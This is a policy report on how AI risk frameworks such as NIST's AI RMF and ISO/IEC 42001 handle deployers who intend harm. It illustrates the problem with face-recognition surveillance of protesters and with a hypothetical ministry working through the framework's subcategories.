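# AI safety frameworks and the deployer who intends harm

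## Accidents, outside misuse and harm the deployer intends

AI safety frameworks are documents that set out how an organisation should find, measure and limit the harm its AI systems might do. Some are voluntary guidelines, some are standards that auditors can certify companies against, and some are policies that AI companies write for themselves. Export controls and laws that ban certain uses have a similar aim but are compulsory. Most of the voluntary documents are written for readers who want to avoid harm and need help doing so. That is a fair assumption about a hospital or a bank, but it is wrong when the organisation running the system intends the harm, as when a government uses AI to find and punish its critics.

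This report distinguishes three parties. The developer (or provider) builds a model or system and supplies it. The deployer uses the system and decides what it is for. The affected people are the ones the deployer uses it on, and they usually have no say. With police face recognition, the developer is typically a software company, the deployer is the police force, and the affected people are everyone who walks past the camera. Sometimes one organisation is both developer and deployer, so no outside party has any control over the technology.

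Safeguards start from a threat model, which describes who might cause harm, by what means and with what access. Leading AI companies use threat models in their safety frameworks, most of which concentrate on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, advanced cyber capabilities and models acting autonomously, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Whoever writes the threat model decides who counts as a threat. A police force writing one for its face recognition system would probably list a hacker who steals the watchlist, an officer who looks up a former partner and possibly a protester who wears a mask to defeat the cameras, but it would not list the police chief who signs the document.

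### Intention and authorisation

In 2022 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for comments on a draft of its AI Risk Management Framework. Schuett and Anderljung, two researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a nonprofit then based in Oxford, replied that the draft paid too little attention to deliberate harm. A footnote in their reply, *Comments on the Initial Draft of the NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (2022), classifies cases by the user's intention and authorisation. In an accident, the user does not intend harm. Intentional harm is misuse if the user has permission to use the system and abuse if they do not.

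In the police example, a false match that nobody wanted is an accident under those tests. The hacker is an abuser, and the officer with a valid login and a grudge is a misuser. If the chief orders the force to identify everyone at a demonstration so that it can punish them, the act is intentional and fully authorised, so it also counts as misuse. But the remedies for the officer's misuse are access logs, supervision and dismissal, and the chief controls all of them.

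So it is also necessary to ask whether the harm went against the deployer's wishes. From here on, an accident is harm the deployer did not want. Outside misuse is harm by a user or intruder against the wishes of both developer and deployer, and it covers both the hacker and the officer. Intended harm is harm to affected people that the deployer either aims for or accepts as a means to its purpose. When the deployer is a government and the purpose is to deter dissent or control a group, the intended harm is state repression.

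Schuett and Anderljung were mostly worried about outsiders. They wanted organisations to anticipate "malicious third-party actions", such as using a drug-discovery system to search for toxins. They also asked NIST to add a principle of alignment with human values and intentions, and said that aligning a system with the intentions of its users or operators would be the more practical part. That is sensible advice when the operator means well, but in the police chief's case the problem is that the system reliably does what its operator intends.

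Other writers do count repression as a threat. *A Lifecycle Approach to AI Risk Reduction* (Kangeter, 2024), a study for the US think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, lists human rights abuses among the malicious uses of AI, along with fraud and attacks on infrastructure. Kangeter treats malicious use as a "downstream" risk, one that arises when people use a finished model, and looks for remedies both before and after release. One remedy is human oversight in high-risk applications, which can work well against accidents. Whether it works against intended harm depends on who the overseer is and whom they work for.

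### Ten thousand marchers

A system that causes less accidental harm can cause more of the harm its deployer intends. In a hypothetical case, police film 10,000 people marching peacefully against the government and run face recognition on the footage to punish them for marching. They can choose between two systems. System A correctly names 70% of the marchers and gives somebody else's name for 5%. System B correctly names 95% and misnames 0.5%.

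| Result for 10,000 marchers | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly named | 7,000 | 9,500 |
| Given somebody else's name | 500 | 50 |
| Not named | 2,500 | 450 |

System B is better on every row a tester would look at. Wrongful identifications fall from 500 to 50, so a reviewer looking for accidents would recommend B. But the number of people exposed to reprisal for marching rises from 7,000 to 9,500.

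Whether B does more harm overall depends on how one weighs the harms to the two groups. Let *h* be the harm of punishing a person for marching, and *w* the harm of punishing a person under a mistaken identity. System A then causes 7,000*h* + 500*w*, and System B causes 9,500*h* + 50*w*. B is less harmful only if 450*w* is greater than 2,500*h*, which means that punishing a mistaken bystander is more than about five and a half times as bad as punishing a marcher. Someone who thinks that nobody should suffer for a peaceful march has little reason to accept that ratio, since both people are innocent. An accuracy test in effect sets *h* at zero, and the police set it below zero because they count each punished marcher as a success.

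The arithmetic assumes that the police act on every match, that each false match names a different bystander, and that the same crowd turns up whichever system is in use. The last assumption is doubtful, because many people will stay at home if they learn that the cameras name nearly everyone. The number of people punished could then fall because the repression worked.

Real governments have done similar things. In March 2025 Hungary adopted a law that banned public events portraying homosexuality or sex change and allowed the use of facial image analysis to fine participants (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2025). *EU court says Hungary’s anti-LGBTQ rules breach law* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Viktor Orbán's government had let police use face recognition cameras to identify who attended Pride. Parliament removed the restrictions on LGBTQ content from the child protection law in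 October 2026, only after Orbán had lost power in an election that April (Meduza, *Hungary’s parliament removes Viktor Orbán-era LGBTQ ‘propaganda’ restrictions*, 2026).

*From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six AI systems in six countries, including Sfera, which Moscow introduced so that metro riders could pay with their faces. By 2022 the authorities had used Sfera to identify and detain 141 residents over their part in protests. Many people who had protested before also reported that police arrested them ahead of large holidays, before anyone had planned a demonstration.

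Critics of face recognition have long objected to more than its error rates. *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms* (Guariglia, 2025) restates the position of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital rights group, that face recognition is too dangerous in police hands whether or not it is fully accurate. *A Mulching Proposal* (Keyes, Hutson and Durbin, 2019), a well-known satire, makes the same point. It is written as an audit of a company whose algorithm picks out lonely old people for drones to collect and grind into food. The audit finds that the algorithm is biased, selecting 44.6% of white men who are not transgender but only 3.2% of white transgender women. After the engineers gather more data, the rate for every group lies between 41% and 57%, so the system now counts as fair, although it kills far more people.

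A sequel, *Slurry-as-a-Service* (Hong, Eiger and colleagues, 2026), satirizes newer methods. It describes a firm that tunes the same machine to each community's values and certifies the result with a benchmark that the firm readily admits does not measure moral correctness. Hong, Eiger and colleagues say they do not think all alignment work is evil, but that treating values as a technical problem may not be enough when the technology is meant to do harm.

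Inaccuracy is still not a safeguard. Going back from System B to System A would spare 2,500 marchers but endanger 450 more bystanders. Governments can also use poor predictions to repress people. Sania and colleagues report that Chinese police in Xinjiang combine advanced cameras with simple rules and arbitrary signs of guilt, including facial expressions, to detain people en masse. A tester who reports only an accuracy score, which measures how well a system does its task, leaves the deployer to decide whether anyone should do that task.

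### Whose objectives

Most AI frameworks borrow from risk management, which also leaves the matter to the deployer because it defines risk in terms of the organisation's own objectives. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes a general guide, ISO 31000, *Risk management* (2018), that any organisation can apply to any activity. It defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", where an effect is a deviation from what was expected. A consequence is an outcome that affects those objectives.

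Under those definitions, when the system names a marcher and the police fine them, the force has met its objective as expected, so there is no deviation and, in this sense, no risk. The 450 marchers whom System B misses count as a risk because they are a shortfall against that objective. The 50 misnamed bystanders also count, since they may sue the force or talk to a newspaper. A conscientious risk manager who followed the guide would buy System B, secure the database and prepare for complaints.

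ISO's definition of stakeholders covers anyone affected by a decision, including the marchers, but it doesn't make their interests part of the organisation's objectives. A decent organisation would take those interests into account anyway. But the police could consult the marchers, learn that they are furious, and record their fury as a risk to the operation.

ISO's guide is meant for any organisation, from bakeries to ministries, so it has to leave the choice of goals to its readers. ISO advertises it as a way to "increase the likelihood of achieving objectives", which is valuable when the objectives are decent. Amsterdam's city government built a system called SlimmeCheck to detect welfare fraud, and wanted it to be fair. Sania and colleagues report that, in testing, the developers found it was more likely to wrongly flag applicants who were not Dutch citizens. After a series of bias audits,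 the city scrapped the system, saying its results were worse than those of the existing process. The audits worked because the city did not want the bias they found. If the police in the marchers example ran the same kind of audit, they could use the findings as a list of improvements to request from the supplier.

The Teaching Business and Human Rights Forum's *Human Rights Due Diligence* quotes a United Nations guide on companies' responsibility for human rights, which defines human rights risks as risks of harming people's rights rather than risks to the enterprise. On that definition, the 9,500 are the main finding. The guide adds that harm to people increasingly turns into harm to the enterprise, which gives a company a selfish reason to care. A government that controls the courts and the press has much less reason of this kind. The definition is better, but the organisation under examination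 is usually the one that applies it.

An essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University argues that current AI governance frameworks mostly leave risk management to developers and deployers, who lack independence and often lack the expertise to recognise harm to other people. It recommends that policymakers bring in outsiders, and it cites a partial alternative already in use, the Biden-era rules that specified certain risks US federal agencies had to address instead of leaving each agency to draw up its own list. The essay is mainly about honest organisations with blind spots, but its argument applies with more force to an organisation that fully recognises the harm.

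### When the deployer's intention is mixed

Real deployers are seldom as single-minded as the invented police, because officials disagree among themselves. Flock Safety, a US company, supplies licence plate cameras in more than 6,000 cities, and some states restrict what police may do with the data. Sania and colleagues describe informal sharing arrangements that let federal agents get around those restrictions. The lawmakers in those states see what the federal agents intend as a harm to prevent. When a government is divided, a procedural duty such as recording the purpose of each search can give objecting officials evidence. But investigators found that Flock's police users often entered purposes too vague to audit.

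A deployer may also knowingly accept harm that it does not seek. The Israeli military's Lavender system, which recommended people in Gaza as targets, had an error margin of 10% according to the reporting that Sania and colleagues rely on. The same reporting describes analysts who spent 20 seconds on a target and checked only that he was male. The military says that analysts verify each target against international law and its own directives. If the reporting is right, the military did not set out to choose the wrong targets, but these errors were more than accidents, because the people in charge knew the error rate and went ahead. Risk managers use the term "risk tolerance" for the amount of risk an organisation decides to accept in pursuit of its objectives, and in this case the organisation set the tolerance for a risk that other people bore.

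In other cases, people disagree about whether the use is harmful at all. Thirteen British police forces use vans with live face recognition to look for suspects in crowds. Supporters consider this ordinary policing, while opponents object that it searches everyone who passes. Sania and colleagues found no dedicated law that settles the question, only a patchwork of recommendations that leaves operators wide discretion. A framework cannot classify such a use as an accident or intended harm until someone with authority decides what the police may do.

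### Four questions

What a framework can do against intended harm turns on four practical questions.

If the deployer decides what counts as harm, the risk register will not include the fines for marchers in Hungary. A supplier, a legislature or a court might define harm differently, but each has its own interests, and the Hungarian legislature itself authorised those fines.

A developer that sells software to run on the customer's own computers may never learn what the customer does with it. Even a company that runs the service itself can have very little view of how customers use it. Sania and colleagues note that Flock Safety cannot detect abuse by its own users. The people affected may know only that the police came to the door.

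Detecting harm is of little use unless someone can stop it, for example a supplier that can end a contract or close an account, a government that can refuse a licence, or a judge whom the police obey. Because Amsterdam owned SlimmeCheck, the city could stop it in an afternoon, and nobody outside the city could have done so as easily.

A supplier's refusal does little to hinder the police if they can buy the same thing from a rival or download an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can run without the developer's further consent. Much repression does not need the best model; the Xinjiang detentions relied on simple rules. The effect of a refusal depends on how long the replacement takes to arrive, how much it costs and how much worse it is. If the police had to use System A instead of System B, they would name 2,500 fewer marchers and mistake 450 more bystanders for marchers.

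## The NIST AI Risk Management Framework applied to a face recognition company

In January 2023, NIST published the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)*, on which Schuett and Anderljung had commented. It is a free guide for "organizations designing, developing, deploying, or using AI systems", and NIST describes it as "voluntary, rights-preserving, non-sector-specific, and use-case agnostic". An organisation can adopt all, some or none of it.

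The framework divides risk management into four functions. A hospital that wants software to read chest X-rays would begin with GOVERN by deciding who answers for the software, who needs training and how much risk to accept. Under MAP, it would write down what the software is for and whom it could hurt, then make an initial decision about whether to go ahead. Under MEASURE, it would test the software on patients like its own and check whether it does worse for some groups. Under MANAGE, it would decide which problems to fix first, and switch the software off if it stopped working as intended. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) splits the functions into 72 subcategories, each a sentence or two about something a well-run organisation has in place. For example, MAP 1.5 reads "Organizational risk tolerances are determined and documented."

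### Who decides what is acceptable

The framework's main audience is the people who build, test, buy and run AI systems. A second audience, which "informs" the first, includes people whom a system might affect, researchers, advocacy groups and trade associations. An early NIST concept paper called people who experience harm a "key motivating factor" in the guidance. The final text lists setting boundaries for AI among the things affected people can do, but no subcategory requires an organisation to stay within those boundaries.

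The NIST framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance". Laws, industry norms and policymakers can influence that tolerance, and where no guidelines exist, organisations "should define reasonable risk tolerance". Like ISO's general guide, the framework leaves the choice to the organisations using it, even when other people bear the risk.

Under the framework, if a system presents "unacceptable negative risk levels", for instance because "severe harms are actually occurring", then "development and deployment should cease in a safe manner" until the organisation can manage the risks. This is probably the strongest sentence in the document, but it appears in the introductory part, not among the subcategories. It also covers only "unacceptable" risks, and an organisation that sets its own risk tolerance decides which risks those are.

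The NIST framework mentions misuse in its discussion of security, though none of its 72 subcategories contains the word. Under the framework, a resilient system should cope with "unexpected or adversarial use (or abuse or misuse) of the model or data", which makes most sense if the misuser is someone other than the organization applying the framework.

### Clearview AI

*Application of the NIST AI Risk Management Framework to Surveillance Technology* (Swaminathan and Danks, 2024) applies all four of the framework's functions to Clearview AI, a company whose business many people consider harmful in itself. Clearview has gathered a database of perhaps 40 billion facial images, many of them scraped from social media without consent. Police upload a photograph of a stranger and the software looks for a match. Facebook, Twitter, Venmo and Google have sent the company cease and desist letters,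 and European regulators have fined it. The study is based on patents and other public documents, so it shows what the framework would recommend to such a company, but not what happens when the company follows it.

MAP produced a description of the system and a list of its risks and benefits, such as quicker identification of suspects. In a summary table, Swaminathan and Danks rate the social impact as significant, because of privacy and consent, and the health impact as minimal. The health rating holds only if nothing bad happens to people after the police identify them. Swaminathan and Danks trace bias to the training data, and privacy risk to human misuse and the chance that someone hacks or leaks the database. They attribute the threat to civil liberties mainly to "human misuse of the system".

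A company that attributes the threat to misuse has reason to adopt remedies that work against a rogue officer, such as tighter access and audits of searches. But if a police force identifies protesters on its government's orders, an audit will find no violation because the searches were authorized.

Under the testing programme produced for MEASURE, Clearview should choose metrics for accuracy, fairness and privacy, test in conditions similar to real use, and perhaps bring in outside experts. Swaminathan and Danks recommend six benchmarks, including NIST's own test of face recognition software. Together the benchmarks cover speed, memory use, unusual poses, varied expressions and large numbers of distracting faces. All six measure how well software recognises faces, and none would show whether the police had a good reason to look for the person.

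Under MANAGE, Clearview would plan for encryption, access controls and incident response, which it needed after a data breach in February 2020 exposed customer information. It would also keep the system's performance in line with its intended use. Under GOVERN, the company would write policies that comply with the law, train its staff, define its risk tolerance and periodically review the process. Swaminathan and Danks also advise Clearview to set up an ethics board and reduce its carbon footprint.

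They conclude that the company need not "simply shut down", in contrast with the result under the EU AI Act. They think the technology could be used ethically, though there are many obstacles. They list many changes, and Clearview would be a much better company if it made them all. But they also point out that profit can count as a benefit under the framework. Since the company also sets its own risk tolerance, the process is unlikely to end with advice to close.

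The part of their plan most relevant to intended harm is a checklist for clients. The first item is whether the client's purpose is ethical and legal. Later items cover how much suspicion a search requires, whether the client might abuse the tool, and whether the data sources infringe on protected activities. Each client would have a certified operator who understands the law. Someone who applied this checklist strictly would refuse to help identify peaceful marchers.

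Clearview, or consultants it hires, would apply the framework. Swaminathan and Danks prefer consultants who know the company well to an independent auditor, because consultants can fit the changes to its systems. But consultants are also easier to replace if they turn away profitable customers. They would also learn a customer's purpose mainly from the customer, who can write "public order investigation" on the form. Swaminathan and Danks do suggest one outside check, a rule borrowed from US video privacy law that would require police to get a warrant before coming to the company, which would be valuable in a country with independent judges.

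Swaminathan and Danks also identify gaps in the framework. It has too little guidance on combining, keeping and deleting personal data, and it does not cover parent companies that acquire data from subsidiaries. The gap most relevant to intended harm concerns war. Swaminathan and Danks note that the "risk of physical harm" could count as a benefit for a system meant for use in conflict. Their example is Ukraine, where face recognition has identified Russian soldiers and helped to locate missing people. NIST's definition of risk includes both positive and negative outcomes, and the user decides which is which. Swaminathan and Danks ask for extra guidance on the law of armed conflict, or for a military profile, which would adapt the framework to that sector.

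Such a profile would help an army that intends to obey the law, because the law provides an outside standard for which harms are permissible. Human rights law is the counterpart for police. In January 2025, NIST linked its framework page to a State Department profile on AI and human rights (NIST, 2025), but a government that wants to punish marchers is unlikely to choose that profile.

### A ministry that writes down its purpose

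Clearview describes its purpose as catching suspects. Suppose instead that an interior ministry runs its own face recognition system and openly says it wants to identify people who attend unauthorised protests, fine them, and dismiss those who work for the state. National law permits this. The ministry publicises the punishments to deter people but keeps the system's mistakes secret. It then works through the framework as honestly as it can.

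| Function | Would have to falsify or skip | Could complete honestly, with little effect | Would make the system work better |
|---|---|---|---|
| GOVERN | 1.2, 4.1, 4.2 | 1.1, 1.3, 1.4, 1.7, 2.3, 3.1, 5.1 | 1.5, 1.6, 2.1, 2.2, 3.2, 4.3, 5.2, 6.1, 6.2 |
| MAP | none | 1.1 to 1.6, 2.1, 3.1, 3.3, 5.1, 5.2 | 2.2, 2.3, 3.2, 3.4, 3.5, 4.1, 4.2 |
| MEASURE | 2.6 | 1.3, 2.2, 2.8, 2.10, 2.12 | 1.1, 1.2, 2.1, 2.3, 2.4, 2.5, 2.7, 2.9, 2.11, 2.13, 3.1 to 3.3, 4.1 to 4.3 |
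| MANAGE | 4.3 | 1.1, 1.4, 2.1 | 1.2, 1.3, 2.2 to 2.4, 3.1, 3.2, 4.1, 4.2 |
| Total | 5 | 26 | 41 |

Some of these placements are debatable, and a stricter reader would move several into the first column, but moving most of them would be hard to justify.

Under GOVERN, the ministry can cite the laws that authorise its work (1.1), set its risk tolerance (1.3), publish its policy (1.4), plan the system's retirement (1.7) and have the minister take responsibility (2.3). It can appoint a diverse team (3.1). It can collect outside objections and give them a low priority (5.1). Regular reviews (1.5), an inventory of systems (1.6), clear duties (2.1, 3.2), training (2.2), incident reports (4.3) and feedback from officers (5.2) would all improve the operation.

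Planning for trouble with suppliers (6.1, 6.2) would also help a deployer who intends harm. In its response to the second draft, *Call for Comments AI Risk Management Framework* (2022), the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) noted that the accompanying Playbook, a collection of suggested actions, strongly implied that redundancy was the main remedy for a supplier's failure. The ACLU was concerned with ordinary business failures, but a ministry that keeps a second supplier ready can also carry on when the first one refuses to serve it.

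The ministry has difficulty meeting GOVERN 1.2, which calls for the characteristics of trustworthy AI, including safety, accountability, transparency and privacy, throughout its policies. It cannot honestly profess a "safety-first mindset" that minimises negative impacts (4.1), because it intends some of those impacts. It also cannot tell the public about the system's risks (4.2) while it hides the mistakes.

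The ministry can complete MAP truthfully, because every step only requires it to understand something or write it down. It records its purpose and the likely effects on individuals, including that some will lose their jobs (1.1), its mission (1.3), the value of the system (1.4) and the benefits it expects (3.1). MAP 1.6 gives "the system shall respect the privacy of its users" as an example of a requirement, which here would protect the privacy of police officers. The remaining steps, which cover the system's limits (2.2), sound experimental design (2.3), the cost of errors (3.2) and the competence of operators (3.4), are useful to the ministry.

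The MEASURE function helps the ministry most. Testing in realistic conditions (2.3) would show how the cameras perform at dusk or in rain. A bias audit (2.11) would show which groups the system fails to recognise. Security (2.7) would stop activists from stealing the watchlist. Even an appeals process (3.3) would be useful if the ministry hears appeals from people who were not at the protest and rejects those from people who say that protesting is harmless. Consulting affected communities (1.3) is necessary only "per organizational risk tolerance". The exception is 2.6, which requires the ministry to demonstrate that the system is safe. NIST takes its definition of safety from an international standard, under which a safe system does not endanger health or property, among other things. A system used to fine people does not meet that definition, because a fine is meant to take their property.

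Under MANAGE, the ministry must determine whether the system achieves its purposes and whether deployment should proceed (1.1). The system does, so the ministry deploys it. The ministry must document the remaining risks to buyers and end users (1.4), but that subcategory omits the people being filmed. It must be ready to switch off any system that shows "performance or outcomes inconsistent with intended use" (2.4), which here means a system that identifies too few protesters. The ministry would object only to telling affected communities about errors (4.3).

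The ministry could leave out the five awkward subcategories. NIST lets users choose among them according to their needs and resources, so an organisation that completed the other 67 could still truthfully say it used the framework.

### Errors that cost the regime

How much those 41 steps would help depends on how far testing can improve a repressive system. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026), an article in the *Journal of Democracy*, argues that any system that labels people as risky faces a trade-off that better software can shift but not remove. If officials set the threshold for the label low, they catch innocent people, who then resent the government and learn that obedience doesn't protect them. If they set it high, they miss real opponents.

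The rarer the opponents, the larger the share of alarms that are false. Anastasopoulos and Lian imagine a system that scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats, with 99% accuracy. It will probably catch all ten, but it will also flag 1% of the other 999,990, or about 10,000 innocent people, so only about one alarm in a thousand is correct. Suppose the ministry follows MEASURE diligently and cuts the false alarm rate to 0.1%. The system now flags about 1,000 innocent people instead of 10,000, which helps both the security service and the 9,000 people no longer flagged, but 99% of its alarms are still wrong.

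Anastasopoulos and Lian add that people change their behaviour to avoid detection and that officials manipulate the data. During the pandemic, China gave residents a colour-coded health status that decided where they could go. Some people were quarantined after an erroneous red code and had no workable way to appeal. In Henan province in 2022, officials reportedly turned bank depositors' codes red to stop them travelling to a protest. Public anger grew, and later that year people in several cities demonstrated against the controls.

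In such a system, some steps that would benefit the ministry would fail because they depend on honesty from lower officials. For example, a local official who gets into trouble for reporting bad news will not file candid incident reports under GOVERN 4.3, even if the minister wants them. So autocracies may benefit less from the framework than the table suggests.

But the argument is strongest for systems that try to predict who will become a threat. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI can identify known individuals in controlled settings and help officials sort leads. A ministry with footage of a march only needs to match the right names to the faces, without predicting anything, because nearly everyone in the footage is a target. Testing makes systems better at this kind of task.

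### What critics asked for in 2022

While NIST was drafting the framework, several groups told it that the draft was weak on deliberate harm, on stopping, or on the role of affected people.

The ACLU wanted affected communities to be "key decision-makers". The second draft gave them an "important consultative role". NIST dropped that phrase, but in the final text the communities still inform and advise. The ACLU also asked for more guidance on whether to build a system at all, and for case studies in which an organisation abandons one. It suggested that organisations publish "bright lines that they refuse to cross" and the conditions under which they would withdraw a system. The final text includes the go/no-go decision after MAP, which was already in the draft, and the decision in MANAGE 1.1. No subcategory calls for public bright lines. Publishing them would give outsiders a standard to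 hold an organisation to, although the ministry would set its lines so that its own conduct didn't cross them.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation's *Feedback on the NIST AI Risk Management Framework and Playbook* objected that the draft gave economic risks the same weight as risks to human rights. It also called for procedures under GOVERN 1 to retire harmful systems, such as predictive policing software built on data from departments with unfair practices. The final GOVERN 1.7 requires organisations to retire systems safely and without damaging their own trustworthiness, but it does not make a civil rights violation a reason to retire one.

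Five researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, had more visible success with their *Response to NIST AI RMF 2nd Draft and Initial Playbook* (2022). They proposed the mention of abuse and misuse that now appears in the security section. They also urged NIST to require safety tests before deployment, and the wording of MEASURE 2.6 now reflects that. The researchers asked for MAP to cover beneficial uses that the developer had not planned, as well as "misuse/abuse cases". The final MAP 1.1 includes "potentially beneficial uses" but not misuse cases, although it covers negative impacts in general.

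UC Berkeley also asked NIST to keep the sentence about ceasing deployment. NIST kept it, but changed its scope from systems that present "the highest risk" in the draft to those with "unacceptable" risk in the final version. The ACLU had complained that it was unclear how anyone would or should decide which risks were highest, and the new wording does not resolve that problem.

The Berkeley proposal that would have troubled the ministry most was a set of Playbook questions based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. One was how an AI system could affect the rights to association and peaceful assembly. The honest answer would be that the system punishes people for exercising those rights. The subcategories contain nothing so specific. They mention only the rights of third parties, in the phrase "intellectual property or other rights".

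### Guidance since 2023

NIST's later documents are also written mostly for organizations willing to follow them. The Generative AI Profile, from July 2024, adapts the framework to systems that produce text, images and other content. It lists twelve risks, ranging from confidently stated falsehoods to help with chemical and biological weapons, and suggests actions for each. A separate draft on managing the misuse of dual-use foundation models, which NIST revised in January 2025, advises developers of powerful general-purpose models on how to keep malicious outsiders from using them for purposes such as weapons development or cyberattacks.

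NIST has continued in this direction, but now calls AI "super intelligence", or SI. Its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announces a report on a meeting of more than 400 people in May 2026. It covers attacks on AI systems and harms from "misuse, malfunction, or unintended actions". The ministry's system hasn't malfunctioned or done anything unintended, and the ministry would deny misusing it. In November 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited comments on another draft. "Uplift" usually means how much more a person can do with an AI system than without it. Testers mostly measure this for would-be terrorists and hackers, but they could also measure how many more dissidents a police force can track.

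NIST is revising the framework. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change, according to a note above the online version of NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023). NIST (2026) still included the instruction in a presentation in March. The change would probably affect GOVERN 3, on workforce diversity, and possibly the environmental assessment in MEASURE 2.12. It would have little effect on the five steps that the ministry would have to falsify or skip, and none on who sets risk tolerance. But it shows that the framework's list of harms depends on the government of the day, which is a problem if a government is causing the harm.

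### Laws that reward use of the framework

A legislature can define harm for an organisation that would rather define it for itself. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, passed in 2025, prohibits, among other things, developing or deploying an AI system with the sole intent of infringing people's rights under the US Constitution. Those rights include peaceful protest, so the Act defines a harm that the framework leaves open.

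The word "sole" makes the prohibition narrow, because a police force that tracks protesters can nearly always say it also wants to prevent crime. Only a deployer as candid as the imaginary ministry would be easy to catch, and the best evidence against it would be the statement of purpose it wrote under MAP 1.1.

The act also gives a defence to those who discover their own violation through an internal review, if they substantially comply with the Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework. This sensibly rewards a company that finds a fault and reports it, but it should be of little use to a deployer who intended the harm, since that deployer knew its intention before any review. The defence might matter more when a company's head office finds out what one department has been doing.

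Colorado's AI act, as passed in 2024, mainly addressed discrimination by automated systems that make important decisions. It offered a similar defence to companies that found and corrected violations and followed either NIST's framework or ISO/IEC 42001, a certifiable standard that NIST has published a guide to matching with its own. The legislature postponed the act before it could take effect. In both states, following the framework can help a company show in court that it tried hard enough to avoid harm, but it is much weaker evidence of what the company was trying to do.

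### What a voluntary tool can still do

NIST wrote the framework as a voluntary guide for organisations that want help, so a ministry that was never expected to adopt it may be an unfair test. NIST acknowledges that the framework alone will not "provide the appropriate incentives", and that there may be contexts to which a risk management framework is not yet readily applicable. Failing to stop deployers who intend harm does not make it a worse guide for organisations that want help. Most organisations that use AI are more like the hospital than the ministry, and a hospital that followed the framework would probably hurt fewer patients.

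This reply works against calls to scrap the framework, but it does little to answer the ACLU, which wanted a way to enforce it. The ACLU called it unrealistic to expect companies to decide voluntarily whether to give up profit from a tool they had invested in. It said incentives would continue to favour profit without a regulator or a binding agreement with a third party. A repressive ministry is an even harder case, because it would have to give up its purpose as well as some revenue.

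People other than the deployer can also use the framework. A city council considering Clearview's software can request the documents that MAP calls for and refuse to buy without them. NIST is working on standard forms for this purpose. According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026), the agency released draft guidance and templates for public-facing documentation in July. An engineer at the supplier who objects to a contract can point to GOVERN 4.1 and ask how the sale fits a safety-first mindset. EFF asked for Playbook material for such people, who care about the framework but cannot make their employers adopt it. A judge who wants to know what a police force intended can order it to produce its statement of purpose, its list of expected impacts and the name of the official who approved deployment.

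Each of these people needs some power that the framework does not supply. The council must control the budget, the engineer needs protection from dismissal, and the police must obey the judge. A ministry that expects to end up in court will also put "public safety" under MAP 1.1. Internal experts can satisfy MEASURE 1.3, so no outsider has to compare that phrase with the list of people the ministry has fined.

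## ISO/IEC 42001 and certified makers of surveillance equipment

Nobody checks whether an organisation that says it uses the NIST framework does so. Under ISO/IEC 42001, an organisation can pay an independent auditor to check its management of AI, and can show customers a certificate if it passes. ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly publish the standard as *Information technology* (2023). Organisations of any size or type can apply it if they provide or use AI. India has adopted the text word for word in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024). In March 2026 the European standards body CEN approved the ISO/IEC text unchanged, which obliged standards bodies in 34 countries, including the UK, to adopt it by September.

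Some makers of surveillance equipment hold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. Huawei received one in March 2026. Hikvision, a Chinese company whose cameras police have used in Xinjiang, has one too, according to its UK commercial director.

### What a certificate attests

ISO/IEC 42001 is a management system standard. It specifies how an organisation sets policies, assigns duties and reviews itself, rather than what its products may do. The best-known standard of this kind is ISO 9001, for quality. A company that makes unattractive umbrellas can get an ISO 9001 certificate if it makes them consistently and fixes the causes of defects.

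A company that wants ISO/IEC 42001 certification has to write an AI policy, assess risks and impacts, choose controls, train staff, keep records and audit itself. The certifier's auditors then check a sample of this work. Under ISO/IEC's general rules for certifiers, *Conformity assessment — Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of management systems* (2015), a certificate is independent evidence that the management system conforms to the standard, works in practice and can consistently achieve the organisation's "stated policy and objectives". If the interior ministry that fines protesters were certified, the certificate would be evidence, among other things, that the ministry can reliably achieve its own objectives.

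### Criteria that the organisation sets for itself

A camera company might want to sell face recognition to a police force that plans to use it on a religious minority. The company begins with what the standard calls its context. It must consider the intended purpose of its systems, and the notes suggest also considering the law, including any prohibited uses of AI, and local norms and ethics. It must then identify "interested parties". This term is as broad as "stakeholders" in ISO's general guide, so it includes the minority. But the company determines which interested parties are relevant and which of their requirements it will address.

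The company also chooses the scope of the certificate. Under the standard, an "organization" can be one part of a larger entity, so a certificate might cover the research laboratory but not the sales office that deals with the police.

Next, top management writes an AI policy, which must suit the organisation's purpose and include commitments to meet applicable requirements and keep improving the management system. The guidance in Annex B adds that the policy should take account of business strategy, how much risk the organisation is willing to take, and the impact on interested parties. A policy that promises to supply the police with reliable tools for public order would probably satisfy the standard.

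On risk, the standard improves on ISO's general guide by requiring the company to assess possible consequences for individuals and societies as well as for itself. But the company then compares the results with its own criteria for acceptable risk, and its managers approve whatever risk remains. A NIST guide that matches the standard with NIST's framework pairs this clause with the framework's subcategory on organisational risk tolerance. *ISO standard offers AI Management System template*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, describes the standard as light on detail and free of prescriptive requirements.

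### The impact assessment

Clause 6.1.4, on impact assessment, is the most likely to expose intended harm. The company must determine what the system's deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse could do to individuals, groups and societies. Because the clause covers intended use, the company can't assess only accidents and hackers. It must also consider the society where the customer will use the system. The guidance recommends considering people's legal position, their physical and psychological well-being, and universal human rights. If the company assessed the camera sale honestly, it would write that the police may detain people for going to a place of worship.

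The company must document this finding and "consider" it in the risk assessment, but it doesn't have to cancel the sale. It can share the result with interested parties if it thinks that is appropriate. The recommendation on human rights is also weaker than the clause, because Annex B uses "should" where the main text uses "shall", and an organisation doesn't have to explain why it omitted any of the guidance.

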